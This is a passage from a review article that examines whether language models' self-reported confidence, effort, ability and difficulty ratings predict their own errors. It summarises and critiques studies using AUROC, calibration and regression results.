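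The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's forecasts about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12 points), and AUROC did not improve. Recalibrating the ordinary reviews with Platt scaling gave better calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But GPT's recalibrated forecasts still aren't useful. With an AUROC of 0.58, they probably all lie fairly close to the 35% success rate, so they barely distinguish one task from another.

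For the other two agents, forecasts fell more on failures than on successes, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude. With this uneven shift, Gemini's AUROC rose by 0.06 and Claude's by 0.09. For example, in one task that the agent failed, a one-line change made a library catalogue request a new field. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of success, but the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it saw that a later function would still drop the field. A reviewer looking for bugs has more to find in faulty code, which may otherwise look as good as correct code.

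However, neither uneven shift was statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). The bug-finding reviewer also averaged 23 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 13 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary reviewer, so the extra information may have come from the longer inspection rather than from the question. Giving the ordinary reviewer the same budget as the bug-finding reviewer would help separate the two explanations.

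### Questions on which one rating ranks well

Overall ratings can do far better on short factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in one reply. The confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, and overconfidence was no longer the main problem. DeepSeek was underconfident when it rated its answers in a separate P(True) step, giving them an average probability of 78% although 91% were right.

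These scores rest on very few failures. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors therefore determines a ninth of its AUROC, which would fall by 0.11 if a single error moved from the lowest confidence to the highest. The scores depend just as much on the labels. The automatic scorer had wrongly rejected four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's, often because the model had worded a name differently. The researchers corrected these by hand, but they checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answer that the scorer had accepted still counted as a success.

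Small changes in wording also affected the ratings. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the question in two equivalent ways, asking for the probability that an answer was right and the probability that it was wrong. Ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% cut-off. Sonnet's AUROC fell from 0.959 with the original P(True) question to 0.927 and 0.909 with the two new versions, while one of the new versions raised DeepSeek's. A comparison of narrow questions with an overall one can therefore depend partly on how the researchers phrase the overall one.

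Results on questions about tables are less favourable, though they come from older models and include many more failures. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tested five models on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence had an AUROC of 0.81. The other four models scored between 0.52 and 0.66, with the lowest score going to GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, whether it was right or wrong. Gemini used a wider range of confidence values, and its mean confidence was 22 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This gap was only 3 or 4 points for the three other models for which Voss reports it.

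Gemini lost its advantage when it was asked separately whether its answer was correct, a method called P(True), and scored only 0.51. The two runs aren't fully comparable because Gemini was rating different sets of answers, with 66% correct in the first run and 75% in the P(True) run. But the pattern recurred on a harder benchmark of 836 table questions, where Gemini's ordinary confidence scored 0.76 and P(True) scored 0.42, worse than guessing. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored higher with P(True) (0.77) than with ordinary confidence (0.72), so neither form of the question is best for every model.

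Asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree is not always better either. On the harder table benchmark, agreement among five samples ranked answers better than either self-rating for all three models that Voss tested this way, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85. On trivia, it did worse than stated confidence, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. In four of DeepSeek's nine trivia errors, three further samples all repeated the same wrong answer. A model may make different mistakes each time it reads or adds up a table, but it tends to repeat a false belief, such as one about a boxer, on every attempt.

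In Voss's results for Llama-3.3-70B, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.315 to 0.029, but AUROC stayed at 0.518. When the fitted predictor also used table size and question complexity, AUROC rose to 0.619, so the overall rating had missed information about difficulty that was visible in the question itself. A model might supply the same information if asked directly how hard the question was.

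### Forecasts about a whole type of task

A user may want to know whether a model is suited to a kind of work before giving it any individual cases. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, using 31 tabular datasets. In one task, the model reads survey answers and estimates the probability that each person has diabetes. Success is measured by how well the estimates rank people with diabetes above people without it, so the quantity to forecast is itself an AUROC.

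The researchers described each task to four models and asked them to forecast their own performance as an AUROC, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a rating from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's forecasts had some correlation with its actual performance, but those of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B had almost none. The subject of the data was also a poor guide to performance. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict several columns in each dataset, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in its AUROC, and differences between columns of the same dataset accounted for the rest. Some columns are harder for any method to predict. When the researchers adjusted for this by dividing GPT-4o-mini's AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, the share between datasets rose to 53%. A model can therefore be relatively good at a subject and still fail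 at a particular task within it.

The best predictor of a model's performance on a task was how much its probability estimates varied across unlabelled cases. When the estimates varied widely from person to person, the model usually ranked people well. The standard deviation of the estimates explained 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across the 31 tasks, and 27% of the variation in Llama's. GPT-4o's average confidence over individual cases also predicted its performance well. Estimates on individual cases therefore predicted performance better than one forecast for the whole task, but they also drew on up to 1,000 rows of data that the model had not seen when it made that forecast.

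### Why stated confidence bunches at a few high values

A model that can choose any number from 0 to 100 uses only a few of them. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and the three most common made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. The most common rating was 95 for GPT-5.2 and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

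Bunching makes ranking worse because ratings can't separate tasks that share the same number. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers at 100 and got 79% of those right, barely above its 78% accuracy on all questions. If these averages held within each set of questions, its AUROC would be at most 0.57, even if its other ratings ranked the remaining answers perfectly. Dai and Wang report 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures, so their ranking results warrant some caution.

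They attribute the bunching partly to a tendency to produce round numbers, which are common in training text. On a scale from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the ratings were still multiples of five, although only a fifth of the available values are. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings bunched even closer to the top.

A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model. Dai and Wang measure this by metacognitive efficiency, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it performs the task. Switching from the 0 to 100 scale to the 0 to 20 scale raised efficiency from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. These gains are modest, and some of them may come from the measure itself, which counts a rating as high if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 0.9. With that cutoff,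 only a 10 counts as high on a scale from 0 to 10, while a 95 also counts on a scale from 0 to 100.

Token probabilities can also break the ties. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next one. When it writes "95", it may have come close to writing "85". Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, replace the written number with an average over the possible digits:

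$$\text{confidence} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

If the model gives the first digit an 80% chance of being 9 and a 20% chance of being 8, and the second digit is certain to be 5, the result is 93. The method works only if the provider reveals token probabilities, and many providers do not.

Across four text-classification datasets, this increased the number of distinct values Qwen3-32B gave from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227. Finer values make it easier for a user to set a suitable cut-off. On film reviews, the user could reach 98% accuracy by declining 28% of the cases, whereas the nearest cut-off available with the written numbers meant declining 40%. But average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. If ties had been causing much ranking information to be lost, breaking them should have raised AUROC further. Merdjanovska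 and colleagues' method therefore largely fixes the coarseness of the ratings, but does little to improve how well they separate the model's correct answers from its errors.

Token probabilities sometimes fail to reveal uncertainty that a model's stated rating leaves out. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 450 short stories about an object hidden in one of several boxes. In 300 of them, the clues did not settle where the object was. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these 300 when it answered in words such as "is" or "might be", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. In the overconfident numeric answers, it gave the token "5" an average probability of 95%, so an average of the ratings weighted by their token probabilities would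 still be at least 4.8.

The researchers then looked for features in the model that are active when it expresses uncertainty. Strengthening 20 of them during generation corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident verbal answers, but only 1 of the 241 overconfident numeric ratings. The question may explain part of this gap, since a model could reasonably report full confidence that the clues leave the answer open. Mazzaccara and colleagues also tested only one small model, with its reasoning switched off. But their result suggests that a model that gives a poor numeric forecast may still have the relevant information, and that a different question might bring it out.

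## Experiments that ask the same model for confidence and for narrower ratings

Bhattacharyya and colleagues have run the most direct test of narrower ratings so far. They asked 12 models to answer a wide range of questions and to rate each answer in seven ways, including confidence. On average, the best of the seven ratings predicted failure clearly better than confidence did. However, much of this advantage seems to come from distinguishing easy kinds of task from hard ones, which users can often do without asking the model.

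### Seven ratings of each answer

GPT-5.2 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash are proprietary. The other nine models have openly available weights and range in size from Llama 3.2 3B to DeepSeek V3.2. The 38 tasks cover eight domains, such as coding, mathematics, science and understanding other people. A standard set comes from BIG-Bench, an older collection of tests. A hard set comes from newer benchmarks, including the competitive programming problems of LiveCodeBench Pro and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Each set has about 400 questions per domain.

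In a single reply, the model answers the question and then gives seven ratings from 1 to 10. Three ratings concern competence: effort, understanding and ability. Another three concern feelings and motives: how pleasant the task was, whether it helped the model reach its goals and how it affected the model's self-esteem. The last rating is confidence. The questions come from cognitive appraisal theory, which describes how people evaluate situations. Bhattacharyya and colleagues test only whether the ratings predict failure and take no position on whether they reflect real self-monitoring.

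Because the confidence question always comes last, a model that has just rated its ability at 9 might repeat the 9 for confidence. To check for such effects, the researchers had four models rate one thing at a time on five of the standard tasks. They compared these ratings with the originals using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.96 for confidence and 0.91 to 0.94 for effort, so the position of the confidence question probably made little difference. The competence ratings also stayed fairly stable when the models chose phrases such as "to a small extent" instead of numbers.

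A factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that rise and fall together, found two groups in most of the larger models. Pleasantness, goals and self-esteem formed one group, while effort, understanding, ability and confidence formed the other. Because effort, understanding and ability overlap with confidence, they can add only a limited amount to a prediction based on confidence. In the smallest models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, all seven ratings fell into one group. Effort in these models did not fall as the other ratings rose, so reversing the effort scale may not suit them.

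Some of the labels also look doubtful. Most tasks count an answer as right only if it exactly matches the key. On 43 moral comparisons with a binary answer key, Claude scored 2.3%, far below chance, while five other models scored 44% to 58%. Claude may have disagreed systematically with the key or used a format that the scorer rejected. If the format was the problem, high confidence in a correct answer would count as a mistake.

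### How much the best rating gains over confidence

The average gains in AUROC, in percentage points (hundredths), were:

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three proprietary models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Nine open models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

Effort or ability was usually the most predictive rating. Pleasantness, goals and self-esteem predicted little, except in small models that did not distinguish them from competence.

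These gains compare confidence with whichever rating scored best for each model. Confidence is one of the candidates, so the gain can't be negative. Even if all seven ratings were equally good, chance would put one of them on top. This effect is small here because, with roughly 3,200 questions in each set, the random error in an AUROC is about one point, and picking the best of seven equally good ratings would add little more than that.

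The larger problem is that a user must choose a rating in advance, and the best choice varies between models. Effort is the obvious candidate because it performed best most often. Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled the data from all 12 models and divided the tasks into 17 overlapping groups by the kind of thinking they require. Across these groups, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.664 and effort 0.682, a gain of only 0.018. Choosing the best rating for each group after seeing the results added another 0.028, for an average of 0.710.

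Averages also hide large differences between models. GPT's effort ratings did worse than its confidence ratings under all five ways of grouping the tasks, by 2 to 5 points on average. For the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, effort ratings did better by 9 to 15 points.

Confidence may predict success less well than narrower ratings partly because models use so little of the confidence scale. Across all models, 37% of the confidence ratings were 10, whereas only 6% of the effort ratings were 1, the value that most strongly predicts success. The problem is worse in the small open models tested in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). Only 3% to 13% of their numeric confidence ratings fell below the maximum, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683. A mediocre rating with more spread could rank answers better. A better confidence scale, such as the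 0-to-20 scale Dai and Wang tested, might close some of the gap without narrower questions.

### Calibration and resolution

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also split the Brier score of the rescaled ratings into its parts. Averaged over the 12 models, the results for the three main ratings are:

| Rating | Calibration error, standard | Resolution, standard | Calibration error, hard | Resolution, hard |
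|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |

Effort ratings had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution on both sets. Their average gap from the actual success rate was 8 percentage points on standard tasks and 15 on hard ones, compared with 21 and 42 for confidence. Most of the gaps for confidence were overestimates, but effort ratings were sometimes too low. On standard tasks, Claude's reversed effort ratings were 17 points too low on average, while its confidence was 3 points too low.

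The calibration result is the weaker of the two because rescaling and recalibration can both change it. A rating can also look well calibrated just by staying near the middle of the scale, as the pleasantness ratings did. Resolution is more informative because it measures how much a rating could lower the Brier score after perfect recalibration. GPT got 38.5% of the hard questions right, so a constant forecast of 38.5% would have a Brier score of 0.237. After perfect recalibration, its confidence ratings would have a score of 0.194 and its effort ratings 0.167.

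On standard tasks, GPT's resolution was almost the same for confidence (0.018), effort (0.016) and ability (0.020). Claude's was slightly higher for effort (0.032) than for confidence (0.026). Gemini's was 0.000 for confidence and 0.010 for effort. Gemini's uninformative confidence ratings therefore probably explain much of the average gain of 10.1 points for the three proprietary models.

### Combining the ratings

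The cleanest test of whether a narrow rating adds information is to fit one logistic regression to confidence alone and another to confidence and the narrow rating together. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compare the two with McFadden's pseudo-R², which measures how much better a model fits the outcomes than a constant forecast does:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\log L_{\text{model}}}{\log L_{\text{constant}}}$$

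L is the probability that a regression assigns to the observed successes and failures. Adding the effort rating to confidence raised R² by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones, with the largest increases in open models. For the proprietary models, no single rating added as much as 0.05 on standard tasks, but the ability rating added 0.115 for Claude on hard ones. Adding all six other ratings raised R² by up to 0.17. The regressions with and without the narrow ratings both include confidence and use the same method, so the narrow ratings must account for the improvement, at least across this mixture of tasks.

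The researchers also tried a plain average of all seven ratings and two more flexible methods, random forests and boosted trees. Both methods combine many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by rules such as "effort above 6". The changes in AUROC, compared with a logistic regression on confidence alone, were:

| Models and tasks | Plain average | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
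| Proprietary, standard | −12.1 points | +3.3 | +5.3 |
| Open, standard | −6.8 | +9.2 | +10.7 |
| Proprietary, hard | −11.0 | +8.2 | +10.7 |
| Open, hard | −10.0 | +14.7 | +16.9 |

The plain average did worse than confidence in all four cases, as expected in theory when several of the ratings are nearly irrelevant. The trees did better, but using them changed both the questions and the statistical method. Trees can use combinations of ratings that a logistic regression misses, such as high effort mattering only when understanding is low. A logistic regression fitted to all seven ratings beat the best single rating by only 2.4 points on average across groups of tasks, with a range of 0.4 to 5.9.

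Trees could also use the ratings to identify the task. If a model always rates chess problems as pleasant and demanding, and usually fails them, a tree can learn to predict failure from that pattern of ratings without learning which chess problems the model will solve. The five-fold cross-validation appears to split individual questions rather than whole tasks, so the training data would include results from other chess problems. Holding out entire tasks would be a fairer test of general self-knowledge.

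In the table, boosted trees with all seven ratings gained 5.3 points over confidence for proprietary models on standard tasks, while the best single rating gained 10.1. This is puzzling because the trees had access to that rating and should have done about as well. They may have overfitted, or the two gains may be measured against different confidence baselines. If confidence is higher when the model is wrong, a logistic regression can reverse the rating, which would make its baseline stronger than the raw rating.

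### Effort on reasoning tasks, ability on recall

Three other language models sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking they require, with moderate agreement. Effort was usually the best rating for tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence did better on tasks that mainly need recall. With the data from all 12 models pooled, the AUROCs for some of the groups were:

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
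|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Procedures and methods | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Fast, intuitive thinking | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest this is because recalling a wrong fact need not take more effort than recalling a right one. But on a long calculation, effort might reflect difficulties along the way. People do not show the same pattern. In an experiment by Hoch, Sidi and colleagues with short logic problems, confidence predicted correct answers better than effort did, while effort better predicted how long people took.

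The results by subject also fit the distinction poorly. Among the hard domains, confidence was most often the best rating for coding, mathematics and multilingual questions, although coding and mathematics require reasoning. For GPT and Claude, confidence was the best rating in more domains than any other rating was, even though another rating did better when the researchers combined all the domains. This is possible because a rating can rank questions well across a mixture of tasks without ranking them well within each task.

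### How mixing tasks raises AUROC

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of type A and 100 of type B. It rates every type A task 2 for effort and succeeds on 90 of them. It rates every type B task 8 and succeeds on 30. There are 120 successes and 80 failures, which make 9,600 pairs. In 6,300 pairs (90 × 70), a type A success has a lower effort rating than a type B failure, so the ranking is right. In another 3,000, the success and the failure are of the same type and tie. The remaining 300 pairs are in the wrong order. This gives

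$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{6300 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3000}{9600} = 0.81$$

Within each type, however, every rating is the same, so AUROC is 0.5. The ratings distinguish the two types of task, but the user can't use them to predict which type A tasks the model will fail. A table of past success rates for the two types would rank the tasks equally well.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a similar example for token certainty, a measure based on the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. AUROC in their example is 0.9 across two questions but 0.5 among repeated answers to each one. They then tested five models on mathematics and science questions, measuring separately how well certainty identifies the questions a model tends to get right and how well it identifies the model's right answers to a given question. With certainty averaged over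 the whole answer, all four of their measures were better at identifying questions than answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' 12 models, all four were close to chance at identifying right answers to a given question.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues pool tasks deliberately, because a general-purpose assistant receives all kinds of requests and may not know which kind comes next. Their AUROCs are a reasonable measure for that situation. They are less relevant to a team that only wants to know which of its log-reading functions will fail. The paper also contains an analysis of AUROC within single tasks, using the best of the seven ratings for each combination of model and task. The following table sets its estimates, for tasks with 50% accuracy, beside the AUROCs for whole groups of tasks:

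| Kind of task | Whole group | Single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Concepts and relationships | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Procedures and methods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Fast, intuitive thinking | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.74 | 0.64 |

AUROC is lower within single tasks in every row. For procedures and methods, nearly half of the advantage over guessing disappears. The last two rows also switch order, so the ratings look better on deliberate thinking only when tasks are mixed.

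Even the single-task figures are probably too high. On a task with 50 successes and 50 failures, AUROC has a random error of about 5.5 points. If seven unrelated ratings were all equally good, choosing the best one afterwards would add about 7 points to the reported AUROC. The actual inflation is smaller because the ratings are related, but many of the tasks have fewer than 100 questions, which increases the random error.

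Effort ratings may benefit more than confidence ratings from mixing tasks of different difficulty. The researchers ranked the tasks by each model's average effort rating, then measured how well the 12 rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.83 on standard tasks and 0.81 on hard ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for confidence. The higher agreement for effort suggests that effort ratings mostly capture something about the task. All the competence ratings, including confidence, had higher AUROCs in domains whose tasks differed more in difficulty.

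The paper does not report the average within-task AUROC for effort and for confidence. Comparing the two would show how much of effort's lead depends on mixing tasks.

### Better ways of asking for confidence

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tried three prompts meant to improve on this experiment's basic confidence rating. One asked the model to reason before answering (chain-of-thought). Another asked it to divide the problem into steps and state its confidence in each step and in the final answer. The third, called top-k, asked for four guesses with a confidence for each. All three generally improved on the basic rating.

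A simple question about ability or effort can match or beat more elaborate questions about confidence. For GPT, the ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, equal to that of top-k confidence and just above the 0.88 of the multi-step prompt. The ability rating also reached 0.89 for Claude, higher than any of the confidence prompts. The effort rating did best for the two open models, with 0.89 for Qwen3 30B and 0.83 for Llama 3.3 70B, well above their improved confidence ratings.

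But this test used only five standard tasks, chosen to represent different patterns of ratings, and their difficulty varied widely. Average accuracy across the models was 89% on questions about cause and effect, 60% on reading comprehension, 57% on unscrambling words, 24% on finding a checkmate and 4% on pronouncing Japanese characters. With equal numbers of questions from each task, a score based only on which task a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.83. Weighting the tasks by their actual numbers of questions lowers this to about 0.80. These figures are approximate because each model's accuracies differ from the averages. Still, most of an AUROC of 0.89 on these tasks could come from recognising which tasks are easy and which are hard.

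### Controlling for length and difficulty

Long questions may be harder, and a model may report more effort on them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this by fitting a logistic regression to the lengths of the prompt and the response, and then adding one rating at a time. In a separate analysis, they replaced length with two difficulty ratings from Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model outside the experiment. It rated how easy each question would be for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. The average increases in pseudo-R² from adding each rating were:

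| Already in the regression | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks: prompt and response length | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Standard tasks: two outside difficulty ratings | 0.0075 | 0.0077 | 0.0098 |
| Hard tasks: prompt and response length | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Hard tasks: two outside difficulty ratings | 0.0059 | 0.0092 | 0.0099 |

Effort still adds more than confidence when the regression includes length, so length clearly does not explain the results. When the regression includes the difficulty ratings, however, every increase falls by more than 80%. Confidence then adds slightly more than effort on standard tasks and considerably more on hard ones, although all the increases are tiny.

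Bhattacharyya and colleagues stress that the competence ratings mostly keep some predictive value in this test. On standard tasks, effort, ability and confidence all remained statistically significant for most models. On hard tasks, effort was significant for only 6 of the 12 models after they added both difficulty ratings, while ability remained significant for a majority. But effort no longer has an advantage over confidence, which matters more for choosing what to ask a model. Effort seems to have been the better predictor mostly because it carried information about difficulty, which another model could supply from the question alone.

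Each regression contains the difficulty ratings and only one rating from the model, so the test can't show whether effort improves a forecast that already uses both difficulty and confidence. It might, if effort and confidence capture different parts of the remaining uncertainty. But Claude Opus 4.7's difficulty ratings are imperfect, so even the small remaining increases may partly reflect difficulty.

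Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, with a rank correlation between size and effort of −0.45 on standard tasks and −0.25 on hard ones. For confidence, the correlations were only 0.25 and −0.08. Because the tasks were the same, the lower average effort shows that the rating depends partly on the model, but it doesn't show that the model can identify the particular questions it will fail.

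*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a stricter test, which compares scores only among items of equal difficulty, measured by how many of three other models solved each item. The paper's own method, which estimates confidence from a model's record on earlier tasks, ranked attempts better than stated confidence did. Its lead was 8 points overall and 5 points with difficulty held constant, so difficulty measured this way explains less than half of it. The same test would show whether effort ratings also keep their lead over stated confidence when difficulty is held constant.

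### Asking about each step

No independent replication of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared yet. A smaller experiment compares overall and narrower questions in another way, by asking about parts of the answer instead of different aspects of it. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, had a fine-tuned Llama model solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and hold conversations about a text from the CoQA benchmark. The model either stated one confidence for its whole solution or conversation, or stated its confidence after each step. One low score was enough to flag the whole response as a likely failure. They also had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same responses in both ways. The AUROCs were:

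| Who gave the confidence | Mathematics, overall | Mathematics, by step | Conversation, overall | Conversation, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |

Asking about each step helped with the conversations, which had 13.5 questions on average. The model answered 81% of the individual questions correctly but got only 16% of the conversations entirely right. An overall rating has to cover the chance of an error anywhere in the conversation, while a rating of one reply covers only that reply. On the mathematics problems, which had about five steps each, the model's own ratings were almost useless whether it rated the steps or the whole solution, and GPT-4.1-mini did much worse when it judged the steps separately. That model may have needed the complete solution to see whether the early steps made sense.

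These results resemble MacGregor and Armstrong's findings with people, for whom splitting an estimate helped only when the parts were easier to judge than the whole. The results come from one small model that ranked its own answers poorly, so they are weak evidence about stronger models. But a simple rule combined the model's step ratings, without weights learned from labelled results, so the improvement on conversations, from 0.502 to 0.624, came from the narrower questions and that rule.

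## What self-rated difficulty and familiarity predict

The effort ratings collected by Bhattacharyya and colleagues seem to have predicted failure better than confidence did, mainly because they reflected how hard each question was. A user could instead ask the model directly how hard a task is, or how familiar the topic is. Both answers can predict failure, but only weakly unless the question specifies who would find the task hard, or what the model should rate its familiarity with.

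### Difficult for whom

A question can be difficult for people, for language models in general or for the particular model that has to answer it. Li, Chen and colleagues show how much these can differ in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). They gave 21 models questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They used earlier student results to measure how hard each question was for people. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. The researchers also estimated each question's difficulty for models from the models' right and wrong answers. The rank correlation between difficulty for models and difficulty for students was only 0.13 on the medical exam and 0.39 on SAT mathematics, the highest of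 the four tests.

Each model also rated how difficult the questions would be for students. When Li and colleagues used these ratings to predict each model's own errors, the average AUROC was 0.56. GPT-5 did best with 0.67, while the two Llama 2 models scored 0.50.

The test behind the paper's conclusion that models lack introspection is not a fair measure of it. The models saw the correct answers while rating, and the prompt asked about students. A model could judge students perfectly and still fail to predict its own mistakes. Some of the best scores also rest on few errors. GPT-5 missed about 32 of the 1,338 SAT verbal questions, so its AUROC of 0.72 there has a random error of about 0.05.

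*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses separate prompts to measure how difficult a question is for people and for the model. In the first, the model estimates what percentage of college-educated people would get the question right. In the second, which the paper uses to measure "self-reported difficulty", the model rates its confidence that it would get the question right. This second rating is an overall self-forecast. A difficulty rating is a separate, narrow report only if it describes the task rather than the model's own chance of failing.

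### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

Akimitsu tested difficulty ratings more directly in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). The exam has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. For each problem, 38 models made ten attempts, and half of the prompts asked for an explanation. In a separate conversation, each model was told to rate the problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

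The correlation between rating and accuracy was −0.185. Models did worse on problems they rated harder, but a linear relationship this weak accounts for only about 3% of the variation (0.185² = 0.034). Akimitsu also divided the pairs of model and problem into four groups by rating:

| Difficulty rating | Accuracy | Accuracy with an irrelevant passage added | Never solved in the original version |
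|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

Only the last group stands out. If every problem in a group gets the same score, the accuracies on the original problems give an AUROC of about 0.60. Separating only the last group from the rest would still give about 0.58. A user could therefore treat a rating above 7.5 as a warning, but would learn almost nothing from the difference between a 3 and a 6.

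The models' average ratings had almost no relation to their average accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.07), so pooling the models probably adds noise from differences in how they use the scale. A single model's ratings might predict its own successes somewhat better. But the pattern does not show that the ratings are specific to the model that gave them, because it would look the same if all the models rated the same few problems as hard and usually failed them.

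The third column of the table comes from an experiment in which Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to the same problems without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. If the models had noticed that the problems were harder for them, their ratings should have risen, but the average rating fell by 0.18 points. That fall may be due to chance (p = 0.071), but the standard error implies a 95% interval from about −0.38 to +0.02, so a rise of more than about 0.02 points is unlikely.

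Adding the passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy. Accuracy fell by 18 points in the easiest group but only 6 in the hardest, partly because many attempts in the hardest group would have failed anyway. With the passage added, accuracy was almost the same across the first three groups. A low difficulty rating is therefore weak evidence that a model will solve a problem that looks routine but contains something misleading.

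The ratings may partly reflect superficial features of the questions. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model wrote 378 questions for data science courses and labelled each easy, medium or hard. Questions with harder labels were longer and more often contained digits, but since the model also wrote the questions, this may only reflect how it writes a "hard" question. Length cannot fully explain the economics ratings, because the irrelevant passage made the problems longer without raising their ratings.

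### Ranking questions by difficulty for the model itself

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), Ezra, Weizman and Azaria asked 15 models to rank multiple-choice questions, in groups of four, by how hard the model itself would find them. The models saw the questions together with the answers. The questions came from ten subjects, including abstract algebra, geography and business ethics. The researchers then asked each model the questions separately. They counted questions the model got wrong as harder than those it got right. If it got both questions right or both wrong, they counted the one with the longer response as harder.

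Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others (68.3% versus 68.7%).

These figures mostly reflect how well the models predict the length of their responses. The reasoning models answered about 88% of the questions correctly, so only about 21% of random pairs of questions contain exactly one success (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). A model could guess at random on those pairs and still reach 70% overall by predicting which response is longer in 75% of the others. That may not require much self-knowledge, because an algebra problem usually takes more working than a geography question. A better test would be the share of pairs ordered correctly among those with one success and one failure.

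Ezra and colleagues also asked each model to write a question that it would probably fail. Nearly all the models then answered their own questions correctly, and one small Llama model asked for the capital of France. The task was almost self-defeating because the models also had to supply the right answer, and a model that can do that will usually give the same answer when asked.

### Inferring familiarity from an explanation

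*Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) proposes a way to detect unfamiliar topics before the model answers. In one of its examples, a user mentioned Skytrofa, a drug for growth hormone deficiency, and GPT-3.5 described it as a treatment for a rare lung disease.

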